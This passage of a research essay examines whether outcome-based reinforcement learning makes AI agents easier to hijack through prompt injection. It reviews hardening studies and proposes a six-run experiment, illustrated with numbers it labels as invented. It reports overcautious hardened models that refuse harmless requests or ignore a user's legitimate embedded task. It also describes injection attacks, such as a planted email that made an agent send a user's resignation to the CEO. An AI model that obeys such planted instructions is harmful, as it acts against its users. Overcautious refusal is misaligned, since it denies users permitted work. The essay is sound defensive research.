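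A phishing page deceives an agent with third-party content, so this result is closer to prompt injection than a test of harmful user requests is. It still doesn't test injection specifically, because a deceptive page may not contain an instruction. Better computer skills probably don't explain the decline, because the judge rated what the agent intended, not whether it succeeded.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares agents before and after they build up a memory of harmless tasks, but the model's weights stay fixed, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of training.

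In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a training method closer to outcome-based reinforcement learning, and their result points in the opposite direction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent to fill in web forms. One language model simulated the web by predicting the next page after each action, and another judged whether the complete attempt had succeeded. Each attempt earned a single reward of +1 or −1, which the algorithm compared with the rewards for other attempts at the same task. The first stage of training contained no injections.

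After three rounds of this stage, the agent completed 79.3% of tasks without an attack, up from 74.9%. Under attack, it completed 54.3%, up from 48.1%. Much of the gain under attack probably came from the agent getting better at tasks in general. Before training, its completion rate under attack was about 64% of its rate without an attack. Afterwards it was about 68%, so attacks reduced completion by only a slightly smaller proportion.

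Hashmi and colleagues don't claim that the first stage made the agent more robust. In a second stage, they trained it against attackers, and an agent that skipped the first stage ended up only 0.44 points worse under attack. They ran the full training sequence only once, and all the attacks took place inside the simulation.

The two studies used attacks with different aims. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, attackers were rewarded for making the agent fail at the user's task, for example by telling it to press a button that erased the form. An agent trained to finish tasks has reason to resist such interference, even if it has never encountered an attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent could obey the injection and still complete the user's task. Hashmi and colleagues measured only whether the user's task succeeded, so an agent that had become more willing to follow injected instructions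 that didn't interfere with the task could still have scored better.

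## Can training against injection hide an effect of capability training?

Yes, if agent training makes a model more likely to follow instructions in planted text, training against injection (hardening) can outweigh that effect, so a new release can still have a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the last one.

Hardening can also shrink the effect until a test can't detect it. Suppose agent training doubles a model's ASR, whatever the starting value. In an unhardened model, ASR might rise from 20% to 40%, which a test of 200 attempts would detect. In a hardened model, it might rise from 1% to 2%, which is only two extra successes in 200 attempts and could easily be chance. A researcher who tested only the hardened model would probably conclude that agent training was harmless.

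### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above tool outputs. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that don't. They taught it to follow compatible instructions by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces with different ranks and training it to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

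For indirect injection, "The Instruction Hierarchy" used a stricter rule, under which the model should ignore every instruction it finds during browsing or tool use. A second model planted instructions in search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to give the answer it would have given without them. Agent tasks reward following such instructions when a README contains a necessary setup step, so agent training and this kind of hardening can work against each other.

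Wallace and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on capability data and hierarchy examples with one fine-tuned on the capability data alone. Adding the hierarchy examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63% and resistance to attacks left out of training, including injections in tools other than the browser, by up to 34%. The two models did about equally well on capability tests, though the one trained on hierarchy examples refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. This comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchy examples, but it can't show how the capability data affected resistance, because both models received that data.

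*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini the instruction hierarchy. In each task, a trusted message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacking model writes a lower-ranked message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break that rule. A short program checks GPT-5-Mini's answers against the rule. This is the same method as in outcome-based training for agents, but here the reward depends on obeying the right source.

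Their formal rule for combining instructions starts from *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Read literally, this rule would allow an agent to obey the supplier's email that asks for the inbox, since the agent can forward the inbox and still summarize the email. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by also telling the model to ignore instructions that are unrelated to the request, even if they don't conflict with it.

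The training carried over to injections of this kind. On an internal OpenAI test that included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, GPT-5-Mini's resistance score rose from 44% to 100%. On the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues mixed some capability tasks, including tool use, into the same training to keep the model's other abilities from declining, so the before-and-after difference reflects both kinds of training.

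*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* also used reinforcement learning, on tasks where system and user instructions either agree or conflict. It reports that attack success rates fell by up to 20 points on safety tests unlike the training tasks, including injection tests. Guo and colleagues point out that this training used fixed attack texts, while their own attacks adapted as the model improved.

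### Preference training and a flattened trend

*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, revised it for agents. In one training example, the user wants a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The desirable answer is a recipe, and the undesirable one is about yoga. The algorithm, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to minimize

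−log σ( β log [π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

where *x* is the input, *y*₁ the desirable answer and *y*₂ the undesirable one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and the model it started from gave it π₀. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the formula responds to changes in these probabilities. The result gets smaller as the recipe becomes more likely than it was at the start and the yoga answer becomes less likely.

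With the original method, Llama 3.3 70B had an ASR of 0% on AgentDojo, but its benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The method always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was sometimes the user's own request, and the model then returned nothing. The low ASR is therefore weak evidence that the model resists injection.

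Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. They also used the starting model's own answers as training examples, because the original answers came from a much older model. The table shows AgentDojo results for four models before and after this revised training.

| Model | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% |
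| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% |

Before hardening, models with higher benign utility also had higher ASRs, and the strongest model's ASR was 23 points higher than the weakest's. After hardening, the order was the same but the gap was only 1.5 points, or about nine cases in a benchmark the size of the original AgentDojo. Someone who saw only the hardened models could conclude that capability had no effect on ASR.

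Four models are too few to establish a trend, let alone to show that agent training caused it, and their developers may have done some hardening before Chen and colleagues began. But the table does show how thoroughly hardening can flatten a trend.

Hardening can also change an agent's abilities. Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility rose by about 25 points after Chen and colleagues hardened it, although they trained it only on general instructions with planted text, not on agent tasks. The original model often failed to write a working tool call or got stuck repeating calls, and the hardened one no longer did. They couldn't determine why. A developer who saw a higher success rate and a lower ASR in a new release might credit agent training for a gain in ability that came from the hardening.

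### Training a model to reason about the injection

*ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write out an analysis before answering. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, each of which breaks the input into tasks, identifies any instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and then answers the request. When the trained model runs, it writes several versions of each reasoning step, and a separate judge model picks the best one. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 14.5% of the time before this training and 2.4% afterwards. On InjecAgent, the rate was 24.5% before and 2.7% afterwards.

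To test whether the reasoning mattered, Li and colleagues trained another model on only the final answers from the same data. On SEP, which plants instructions in the data for short text tasks, attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time against that model and 1.1% of the time against the reasoning model. The judge explains little of this difference, because the reasoning model's ASR was only 4.6% when it wrote one version of each step. On CyberSecEval 2, the ASR was 21.8% for the answer-only model and 3.6% for the reasoning model.

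This matters for comparisons between releases because developers often add reasoning and hardening to the same model. If reasoning makes hardening work much better, as it did here, measuring each effect separately and adding the results would give the wrong total.

The method also did less damage to legitimate use. In one example, the user asks the agent to complete the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks for an outreach letter based on a résumé. A model hardened with Meta-SecAlign replied that it saw no tasks in the email. Many CyberSecEval 2 tasks contain helpful embedded instructions like this. The reasoning model completed 94.6% of the tasks in that benchmark, against 56.4% for the Meta-SecAlign model and 78.2% for the original Llama model. (The abstract also gives the Meta-SecAlign model an ASR of 74.4% on CyberSecEval 2, but in the body of the paper that figure belongs to SEP.)

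A model hardened against injection that overlooks Alice's request has a low attack success rate partly because it has stopped following embedded instructions in general. Further training on agent tasks would reward it for following them again.

### One fine-tune, two kinds of training

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow system prompts more reliably, then gave it preference training. They tested each version on AgentDojo's easiest tasks.

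| Version | ASR | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24% | 24.85% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.91% | 31.82% |
| After preference training as well | 0% | 28.18% |

The percentages are consistent with 330 attack cases, of which 14 succeeded against the original model, 3 after fine-tuning and none after preference training. Fine-tuning made the model both more resistant to attacks and better at finishing the user's tasks, which could be mistaken for evidence that making agents more capable also makes them safer.

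The roughly 151,000 examples that Mu and colleagues used for fine-tuning included both capability training and training against injection. About 38,000 came from datasets of assistants calling tools, and another 12,541 contained attempted prompt injections. The tool examples could have raised the attack success rate on their own while the injection examples lowered it by more. The researchers wanted a model that follows its system prompt, so they had no need to separate the two effects, but their result therefore doesn't show how agent training affects resistance to injection.

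### Repeated hardening in commercial products

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it continuously hardens its Atlas browser agent against prompt injection. It trained a model to find injections that work against the agent. When this attacker finds a new type of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, prioritizing attacks that the current agent fails to resist. In one attack, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI used this attack to harden the agent further. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers.

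The update OpenAI describes included both a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI's account gives no attack rates, and even rates from before and after the update would not separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards.

Regular hardening could also hide a gradual increase in susceptibility. If each round of agent training made the agent somewhat easier to hijack and each round of hardening reversed the effect, the released versions would all look equally safe. The effect would be visible only in checkpoints saved after agent training and before hardening.

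Systems other than Atlas also receive this kind of training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls training models to prioritize the most trusted instructions "a key part of safe deployment." Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to harden Claude against prompt injection, so the attack rates in its system card for Claude Opus 5 combine the effects of hardening and capability training.

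### Does resistance survive later training?

Nobody seems to have hardened one copy of an agent before training it on tasks and another copy afterwards, then compared their resistance to injection. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agents initially resisted nearly all injections but in some runs became very easy to hijack after reinforcement learning on user feedback. Wang and colleagues conclude that a robustness check before deployment doesn't establish whether the robustness will last. But they did no hardening of their own, so their study can't show whether resistance from a method such as Meta-SecAlign would last longer.

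Research on a related defense is discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines models protected against malicious fine-tuning, in which someone deliberately trains a model to comply with harmful requests. All 72 training runs on protected models left the model more harmful than it was at the start. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise about as early as it did in unprotected models. In one run with Llama 2, the harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the capability score also improved. Ordinary agent training isn't meant to remove a defense, so it might do so more slowly or not at all.

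The group formula for outcome-based reinforcement learning suggests how resistance to injection might weaken. Suppose an agent trained to resist injection follows a README's setup step in only 1% of attempts, and the task can't succeed without that step. In about 92% of groups of eight attempts, no attempt follows the step, so all eight fail and the agent learns nothing from the group. In nearly all the other groups, exactly one attempt follows it. If that attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, which makes the agent more likely to follow the step next time. Once the agent follows the step in 5% of attempts, about a third of groups contain at least one attempt that does, up from about 8%.

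Hardening could therefore hold for a long time and then fail quickly. A test early in agent training might find no change in an agent that was about to lose its resistance. This example assumes that relearning to follow READMEs also makes an agent more willing to follow injections, which is the weakest assumption in the original argument too.

### The right reward or a narrow defense?

On an optimistic reading, agents are vulnerable to injection because of what developers reward, and a better reward can fix this. Guo and colleagues' results support this view, since a model they trained to guard PINs and obey formatting rules also learned to ignore malicious instructions in emails. Chen and colleagues likewise trained on general text tasks, and injections then succeeded less often in tests of tool use and web browsing. When Wang and colleagues praised an agent for leaving unrequested tasks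 alone as well as for doing requested ones, it obeyed far fewer injections, though they tested this only with written skills. If these results hold more widely, developers could avoid much of the damage by rewarding agents for both behaviors during training.

On the pessimistic reading, hardening protects a model only from attacks like those used in its training. On one set of text tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against the hardened Llama 3.3 70B only 0.5% of the time, but an adaptive attack with access to the model's internals succeeded 47.1% of the time. The same adaptive attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original model, so the hardening still helped. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved.

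Guo and colleagues also found limits to the training's protection. Paid human attackers who could refine their attempts still got the model to break the rules in 11.7% of tasks after training, down from 36.2% before. When the researchers trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the hardened GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

Resistance can also depend on where the planted text appears. *TRACER* (2026) hardened models using different formats for untrusted text. A 3-billion-parameter model hardened on retrieved documents had an ASR of 6.1% in that format, down from 65.5%. Hardening on tool outputs never brought the ASR that low, but the protection was more even, with ASRs between 15.0% and 20.2% across all four formats tested.

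I think both readings are partly right, because these defenses seem to carry over to new settings better than to new attackers. Most of the good results outside the training tasks come from fixed attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested injections in tools their model had not trained on, but they took the attacks from the same attacking model that had supplied the training data. GPT-5-Mini's perfect score on an internal test was also against a fixed set of attacks.

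If hardening fails first against new attackers, agent training could make a hardened model easier to hijack while the success rate of familiar attacks stays near zero. The added vulnerability would show up first against attackers who adapt to the model.

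## Which training runs would have to be compared to blame outcome-based reinforcement learning?

Researchers could separate the main explanations for a rise in attack success rate (ASR) by training copies of one model in different ways and then running the same attacks on each copy. Nobody appears to have published the full set of runs. Wang and colleagues came closest, but most of their controls changed an agent's written skills rather than its weights.

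All the copies must come from the same checkpoint, because two checkpoints with equal scores can respond very differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of the open model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Training could likewise affect two agents very differently even if they resist injection equally well at the start.

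The starting checkpoint should already be able to call tools. It should complete tasks and follow useful embedded instructions in some attempts but not all, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts.

### The six runs

| Run | Training after the shared checkpoint | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | The test changed, not the agent |
| b | Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, up to run d's benign utility | Imitating successes would have had the same effect |
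| c | Outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that never need embedded instructions | Any reward for finished tasks would have had the same effect |
| d | Outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that do need them | None: this is the run under suspicion |
| e | Run d with its rewards shuffled | The updates changed the agent, whatever they rewarded |
| f | Run d plus tasks in which obeying an unauthorized instruction loses reward | An agent that learns to use embedded instructions must also become easier to hijack |

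In run d, a necessary setup step might appear only in a project's README. Run c would use the same projects but move that step into the user's request. Researchers would also have to remove other useful instructions from run c's tool outputs, such as error messages that name the next command. They would probably miss some, which would make the difference between runs c and d look smaller than it is.

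The usual ways of choosing training tasks could break this pairing. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, drops tasks the model already solves reliably and, in most stages, tasks it never solves. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) removed software tasks that its model solved in all 16 attempts. A task gets easier when the setup step moves into the request, so such a filter would keep different projects for runs c and d. Researchers should keep a project only if both versions pass the filter.

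Run b needs successful attempts to imitate, and these should come from the starting checkpoint itself. *SETA* used its terminal tasks for supervised fine-tuning as well as for GRPO, and kept only the 1,112 attempts that earned full reward, but a teacher model made those attempts. A student trained on them may also learn how the teacher treats embedded text, which would confound the comparison with run d.

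Success still has some influence in run b, because the model imitates attempts that were selected for succeeding. On run d's tasks, most of those attempts will have followed the README. If rewarding success teaches a model to obey embedded text, imitating selected successes should teach some of that obedience too. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from failed attempts and keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes.

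Reinforcement learning could weaken resistance to injection less than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier knowledge and abilities. Models forgot more when their output probabilities on the new task moved further from those of the starting model, and reinforcement learning tended to move them less. If models lose resistance to injection in the same way as other earlier abilities, run b may lose more of it than run d.

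### Why shuffled rewards are a useful control

Run e would use the same tasks and algorithm as run d, but the software would randomly shuffle the rewards within each group of attempts, so that reward no longer depended on success. In the earlier example with eight attempts, five would still get an advantage of +0.77 and three an advantage of −1.29, but chance would decide which. Over many shuffles, the average advantage of attempts that followed the README would be zero, so the rewards would not favor following it.

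As run d's agent improves, its groups contain more successes, which changes the size of the updates. Run e's agent may not improve in the same way. To keep the runs comparable, researchers could give run e the rewards that run d earned on the same task at the same step, in random order.

Random rewards can still change a model a great deal. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the limit allows larger increases for tokens that were already likely, so random rewards might strengthen existing behavior. An agent that usually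 follows instructions in READMEs could then follow them more often without any reward for doing so.

The prompts also affect the results of training. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards after replacing the questions in its mathematics prompts with random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they contained only random tokens. Run e therefore needs exactly the same prompts as run d.

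The shuffled run also needs repeating, because a single one could show either almost no drift or a great deal. In another of their experiments, 16 runs with random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy by only 4.5 points on average, but the best run raised it from 13.5% to 80%.

### Adding tasks that penalize unauthorized obedience

In run f's extra tasks, a file contains an instruction that the user didn't ask the agent to follow, and the agent earns no reward if it obeys. Runs c and d should include the same files, but their checker should ignore whether the agent obeyed. Run f then differs from run d only in the penalty. Wang and colleagues found that a similar contrast greatly reduced ASR when the agent learned written skills. Run f would test whether it also works when training changes the weights.

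Run f could also go too far and train the agent to ignore all embedded instructions. Dhouib and colleagues saw a related trade-off when they lengthened one kind of hardening from 313 to 625 steps. A Nemotron model kept getting more resistant, but its other abilities declined unevenly. In Gemma and Qwen models, the longer training mainly reduced utility and added little resistance. Researchers should therefore test run f at several checkpoints and check that its agent still follows embedded instructions when the user wants it to.

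### The effect as a difference in differences

To estimate an effect, researchers would subtract the change in a comparison run, *x*, from the change in run d:

effect = (ASR after run d − ASR before run d) − (ASR after run *x* − ASR before run *x*)

This formula is a difference in differences. When both runs start from the same checkpoint, their "before" values are the same, so the formula reduces to the difference between the final ASRs. The full version still shows whether a gap comes from a rise in run d or a fall in the other run, and it is necessary for comparing public checkpoints trained from different starting models. For run a, the "after" value comes from testing the untouched model again at the end. If its ASR has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

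The following numbers are invented.

| Run | ASR before | ASR after | Change (points) | Run d's change minus this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: no training | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| b: imitation | 10% | 18% | +8 | 12 |
| c: no embedded instructions needed | 10% | 14% | +4 | 16 |
| d: embedded instructions needed | 10% | 30% | +20 | 0 |
| e: shuffled rewards | 10% | 12% | +2 | 18 |
| f: unauthorized obedience penalized | 10% | 9% | −1 | 21 |

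Run d, which used reinforcement learning, raised ASR by 20 points. That is 12 points more than run b, which used imitation on the same tasks and reached the same benign utility. A developer choosing between the two training methods would want to know this difference.

Subtracting run c's change leaves 16 points, which is the effect of using tasks that require the agent to obey embedded text. This figure would help a developer choose training tasks. Subtracting run e's change leaves 18 points, which is the effect of rewarding success rather than giving rewards at random.

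These three estimates can't be read as shares of the total rise, because each compares all of run d with a different alternative. They add up to 46 points, more than twice the rise.

If run b had instead ended at 29%, subtracting its change would leave only 1 point, while the other two estimates would stay at 16 and 18. The tasks would still make the agent easier to hijack, and rewarding success would still matter. But replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of successful attempts would barely reduce this vulnerability.

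A seventh run, trained to imitate successful attempts at run c's tasks, would show whether reinforcement learning teaches obedience to embedded text more strongly than imitation does. If it ended at 13%, using tasks that require following embedded instructions would add 5 points under imitation (18 − 13) and 16 under reinforcement learning (30 − 14), a difference of 11 points. Liu and Qian (2026) use the same two-by-two arithmetic in *Reach or Solve?* to study why reinforcement learning improves agents.

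### Equal training steps and equal benign utility

Agents can become more useful and easier to hijack at the same time. In one of Wang and colleagues' skill experiments, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the summary the user wanted 44.2% of the time before learning and 97.5% afterwards, while the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. Comparing this agent with an equally able one that learned in another way would help show how much of such a rise comes from ability.

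Suppose that after 100 updates, run d's agent completes 60% of ordinary tasks and has an ASR of 24%, while run c's agent completes 45% and has an ASR of 12%. After 200 updates, run c's agent also completes 60%, and its ASR is 20%. The ASR gap is 12 points after the same number of updates but 4 points at the same task completion rate. Most of the 12-point gap could then reflect run d's agent learning faster.

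If the runs are compared only at equal utility, run c's agent has had twice as many updates, and some of its rise from 12% to 20% could be drift from the extra training. A gap that appears at both equal steps and equal utility is harder to explain by either ability or the amount of training. Run e may never reach run d's utility, and then only the comparison at equal steps is possible.

A step also means different things in different methods. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which studied agents that act on images, started supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same weights. It fine-tuned on 2,400 expert runs per environment, four times each, to make the volume of updates comparable with reinforcement learning. Run b needs a similarly matched volume of updates and a checkpoint with the same benign utility as run d.

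Benign utility should be measured on the kind of task that the attacks will interrupt. In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write scripts that install everything a software project needs. They tested versions trained with supervised fine-tuning only, reinforcement learning only, and both.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Projects set up (of 420, in five tries) | Terminal tasks solved (of 80, in ten tries) |
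|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77 | 9 |
| Both | 103 | 4 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at writing setup scripts but worse at terminal tasks that take several turns. If researchers matched two versions by their skill at writing setup scripts and then tested them with prompt injections in a terminal, the fine-tuned version might look resistant because it could hardly do anything there.

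### Why defensive training must be absent or identical

OpenAI includes prompt injection attacks in the same reinforcement learning that teaches GPT-5.6 to do tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the model that generates these attacks and reports that earlier versions had contributed to training since GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.6 before and after this stage would therefore measure the combined effect of training to do tasks and training to resist attacks.

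The simplest solution is to leave defensive tasks out of runs a to e and start from a checkpoint with little hardening against prompt injection, since hardening can hide small increases in susceptibility.

A developer might instead want to know what agent training does while hardening continues. Every run except run a would then need the same attacks at the same steps, and those attacks would have to make up the same share of each run's training. An attacking model that adapts to each agent wouldn't meet these conditions, because agents that became easier to hijack would face different attacks from the others. Researchers could record one set of attacks and use it in all of those runs.

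### What different results would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| ASR rises in run d, but hardly changes in b, c, e or f | Outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that need embedded instructions makes the agent easier to hijack, and penalizing unauthorized obedience prevents it |
| ASR rises equally in b and d, but not in c or e | Learning from successes on these tasks causes the rise, and reinforcement learning is no worse than imitation |
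| ASR rises equally in c and d, but not in b or e | Reinforcement learning for finished tasks makes the agent easier to hijack even if it never has to obey text it finds |
| ASR rises equally in d and e, but not in b | The reinforcement learning updates weaken resistance even when rewards are unrelated to success |
| ASR rises equally in b, c, d and e | Further training of any kind weakens the resistance the model started with |
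| ASR is higher in d than in b and c at equal steps, but not at equal utility | Greater ability explains most of the difference |
| ASR rises more in b than in d | Imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning |
| ASR doesn't change in any run | The training has no effect large enough for the test to detect |
| ASR falls in c and d, but not in b or e | Rewarding finished tasks makes the agent more resistant, perhaps because it learns to keep to the user's request |
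| ASR falls in c and falls less, or rises, in d | Rewarding finished tasks helps, but needing embedded instructions cancels some or all of the benefit |
| ASR falls in f, and the agent also stops following authorized instructions | The agent has learned to distrust embedded text in general |

Real results would probably mix several of these patterns, as the invented numbers do. Partial rises in runs b, c and e would mean several causes contribute.

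If the experiment found no effect, researchers would also need to check whether run d's agent follows READMEs more often after training than before. If it doesn't, the training failed to teach the obedience that was supposed to spread to attacks, and the experiment leaves open what would happen if training did teach it. An unchanged average can also hide opposite changes for different kinds of injection.

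### Checkpoints that already exist

Attacking released models costs much less than training new ones. The most useful releases include checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

Liu and Qian used four such pairs, all from the Qwen family. Three are from Agent-STAR, which plans trips by looking up information with tools, and have checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fourth is from SkillRL, which does household tasks in a text simulation, and has 7 billion parameters. Neither kind of task seems to depend on obeying instructions in what the agent reads, so these pairs resemble run c and its starting point. A consistent rise in ASR would therefore be evidence about agentic training, but not about the reward specifically. Agent-STAR is the more realistic target because an attacker's text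 could appear in a tool's response.

The later checkpoint may also read more injections because it gets further through its tasks. In household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, Liu and Qian's reinforcement learning agent came within two actions of success about six times as often as the fine-tuned one. To control for this, Liu and Qian replay one agent's run up to a chosen point and let another agent continue from there. Researchers could replay a run up to the moment when an injection appears, then let each checkpoint take over. Any difference in what the checkpoints did next could not then be due to one reaching the injection more often.

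Kovrigin and colleagues' models are closer to the README situation, because they write setup scripts from a project's files. The original model, the version with only fine-tuning and the version with only reinforcement learning correspond roughly to runs a, b and d. Kovrigin and colleagues say their model checkpoints are online, so the first step would be to check whether all three trained versions are among them. Someone could then add an instruction to a README to install a package the project doesn't need, and count how many of the resulting scripts would install it, without running them.

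We could conclude little about full agents from the result, since these models write one script without reading any tool outputs. Kovrigin and colleagues also took their fine-tuning examples from the larger Qwen3-32B and required only that the scripts run without an error. For reinforcement learning, they based the reward on GPT-4.1's prediction of how well each script would work.

*CodeScout* (2026) released the code, data and weights for agents that use a terminal to find the parts of a program relevant to a problem. Finding code rarely requires following instructions in a file, so this project also approximates run c, but its agents read real software projects where an attacker could plant text. Olmo 3 has more publicly released training stages than these projects, though Latif and colleagues caution that its branches differ in data and objectives. Yang and colleagues have published the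 code for their search agents, so others could retrain the agents and test their susceptibility to prompt injection during training.

None of these projects includes runs c and d on matched tasks, or a run with shuffled rewards, so someone would have to train them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) looks like a practical starting point. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4% using only reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples. Its code, training scripts and data pipeline are public. All six runs could start from the same public model, and the main new work would be writing two versions of each task.

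A smaller project could repeat Wang and colleagues' skill controls with reinforcement learning. The task-free and authorization-aware conversations would provide small versions of runs c and f. To test an outcome-based reward, the project would also have to score each attempt as a whole instead of scoring each turn.

### What only developers could test at full scale

Outside researchers can train small agents, but a developer's runs are much larger. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* trained software agents in batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 tasks. Each attempt could take up to 200 turns and use up to 256,000 tokens of context. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of four, so their runs may not show what happens at that scale.

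Chang and colleagues trained at an intermediate scale, with a model of 106 billion parameters (12 billion active at a time) and 8 to 32 computing nodes for the reinforcement learning stages. The service that runs the coding agents' isolated environments can hold about 10,000 of them at once and costs about $10,000 a month to maintain. The coding stage still stopped when its compute budget ran out, after gains of 1.4 and 2.2 points on two tests. The general-agent stage might be better for a comparison because it raised success on simulated retail customer service from 74.0% to 83.8%, and a clear gain makes it easier to compare checkpoints at equal utility. Even so, six runs of one stage would cost several times as much as the original run.

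Outsiders could not do all of this work even with enough money, because only a developer can measure how many of its training tasks reward obedience to embedded text, or attack the checkpoints it saved during training. For a model like GPT-5.6, saved checkpoints may not be enough, because task training and hardening against injection took place together. OpenAI would need to copy a checkpoint from partway through training, then continue training one copy with the injection attacks and another without them.

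The same method could test the effect of the tasks. A developer could continue two branches without injection attacks, one with the useful embedded instructions moved into the user's request and one with them left in the files. This would reproduce runs c and d with the developer's own data and scale, at a fraction of the cost of training two complete models. Short branches would show the effect only at that point in training, so the developer would want to repeat the comparison from an earlier and a later checkpoint.

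## How should the checkpoints be tested, and how many runs are needed?

To compare two checkpoints, researchers need to test both on several hundred different attack cases under identical conditions. To compare two training methods, they also need several training runs of each, because two runs of the same method can produce very different agents. Testing one pair of checkpoints more thoroughly doesn't make up for having too few training runs.

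### The same conditions for every checkpoint

Every checkpoint should get the same tasks, tools, prompts, harness and step limit. A step limit is safer than a spending limit, because a checkpoint that reasons longer after reinforcement learning would reach the spending limit sooner. In *INFUSE*, a spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, which made the model look resistant to prompt injection.

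Each checkpoint should also get the same thinking budget, since longer thinking can change the attack success rate (ASR) even when the weights are the same. A second test could let each checkpoint think for as long as it normally would, which is closer to what users would get.

The injection also has to be in the same place for every checkpoint. Sakib and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a defense that repeats the user's request. The defense lowered ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% when the injections were in tool outputs, but ASR rose from 51.1% to 54.6% when the same injections were in tool descriptions. Training could also lower ASR in one place and not in the other.

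Each checkpoint should then face four conditions. In this example, the attacker wants the agent to create a file.

| What the user asks for | What the email contains | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the email | No embedded instruction | Benign utility |
| A summary of the email | An instruction to create a file | Follow rate, completion rate and ASR |
| A summary, and whatever the email asks for | The same instruction | Execution with authorization |
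| The file itself | Nothing, because there is no email | Ability to do the attacker's task |

The third condition identifies agents that resist injections only because they no longer act on embedded text. One of Wang and colleagues' trained agents had an ASR of only 7.5%, but it also carried out none of the embedded tasks its user requested.

The fourth condition helps separate obedience from competence. Suppose ASR rises from 10% to 20% during training, while the agent's success at creating the file on direct request rises from 40% to 80%. If the agent succeeds about as often when it attempts an injected task as when it attempts a requested one, it tried to follow a quarter of the injections both before and after training, and greater ability explains the whole rise. This correction is rough because an agent may do worse at a task that interrupts another one.

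### Recording what the agent did

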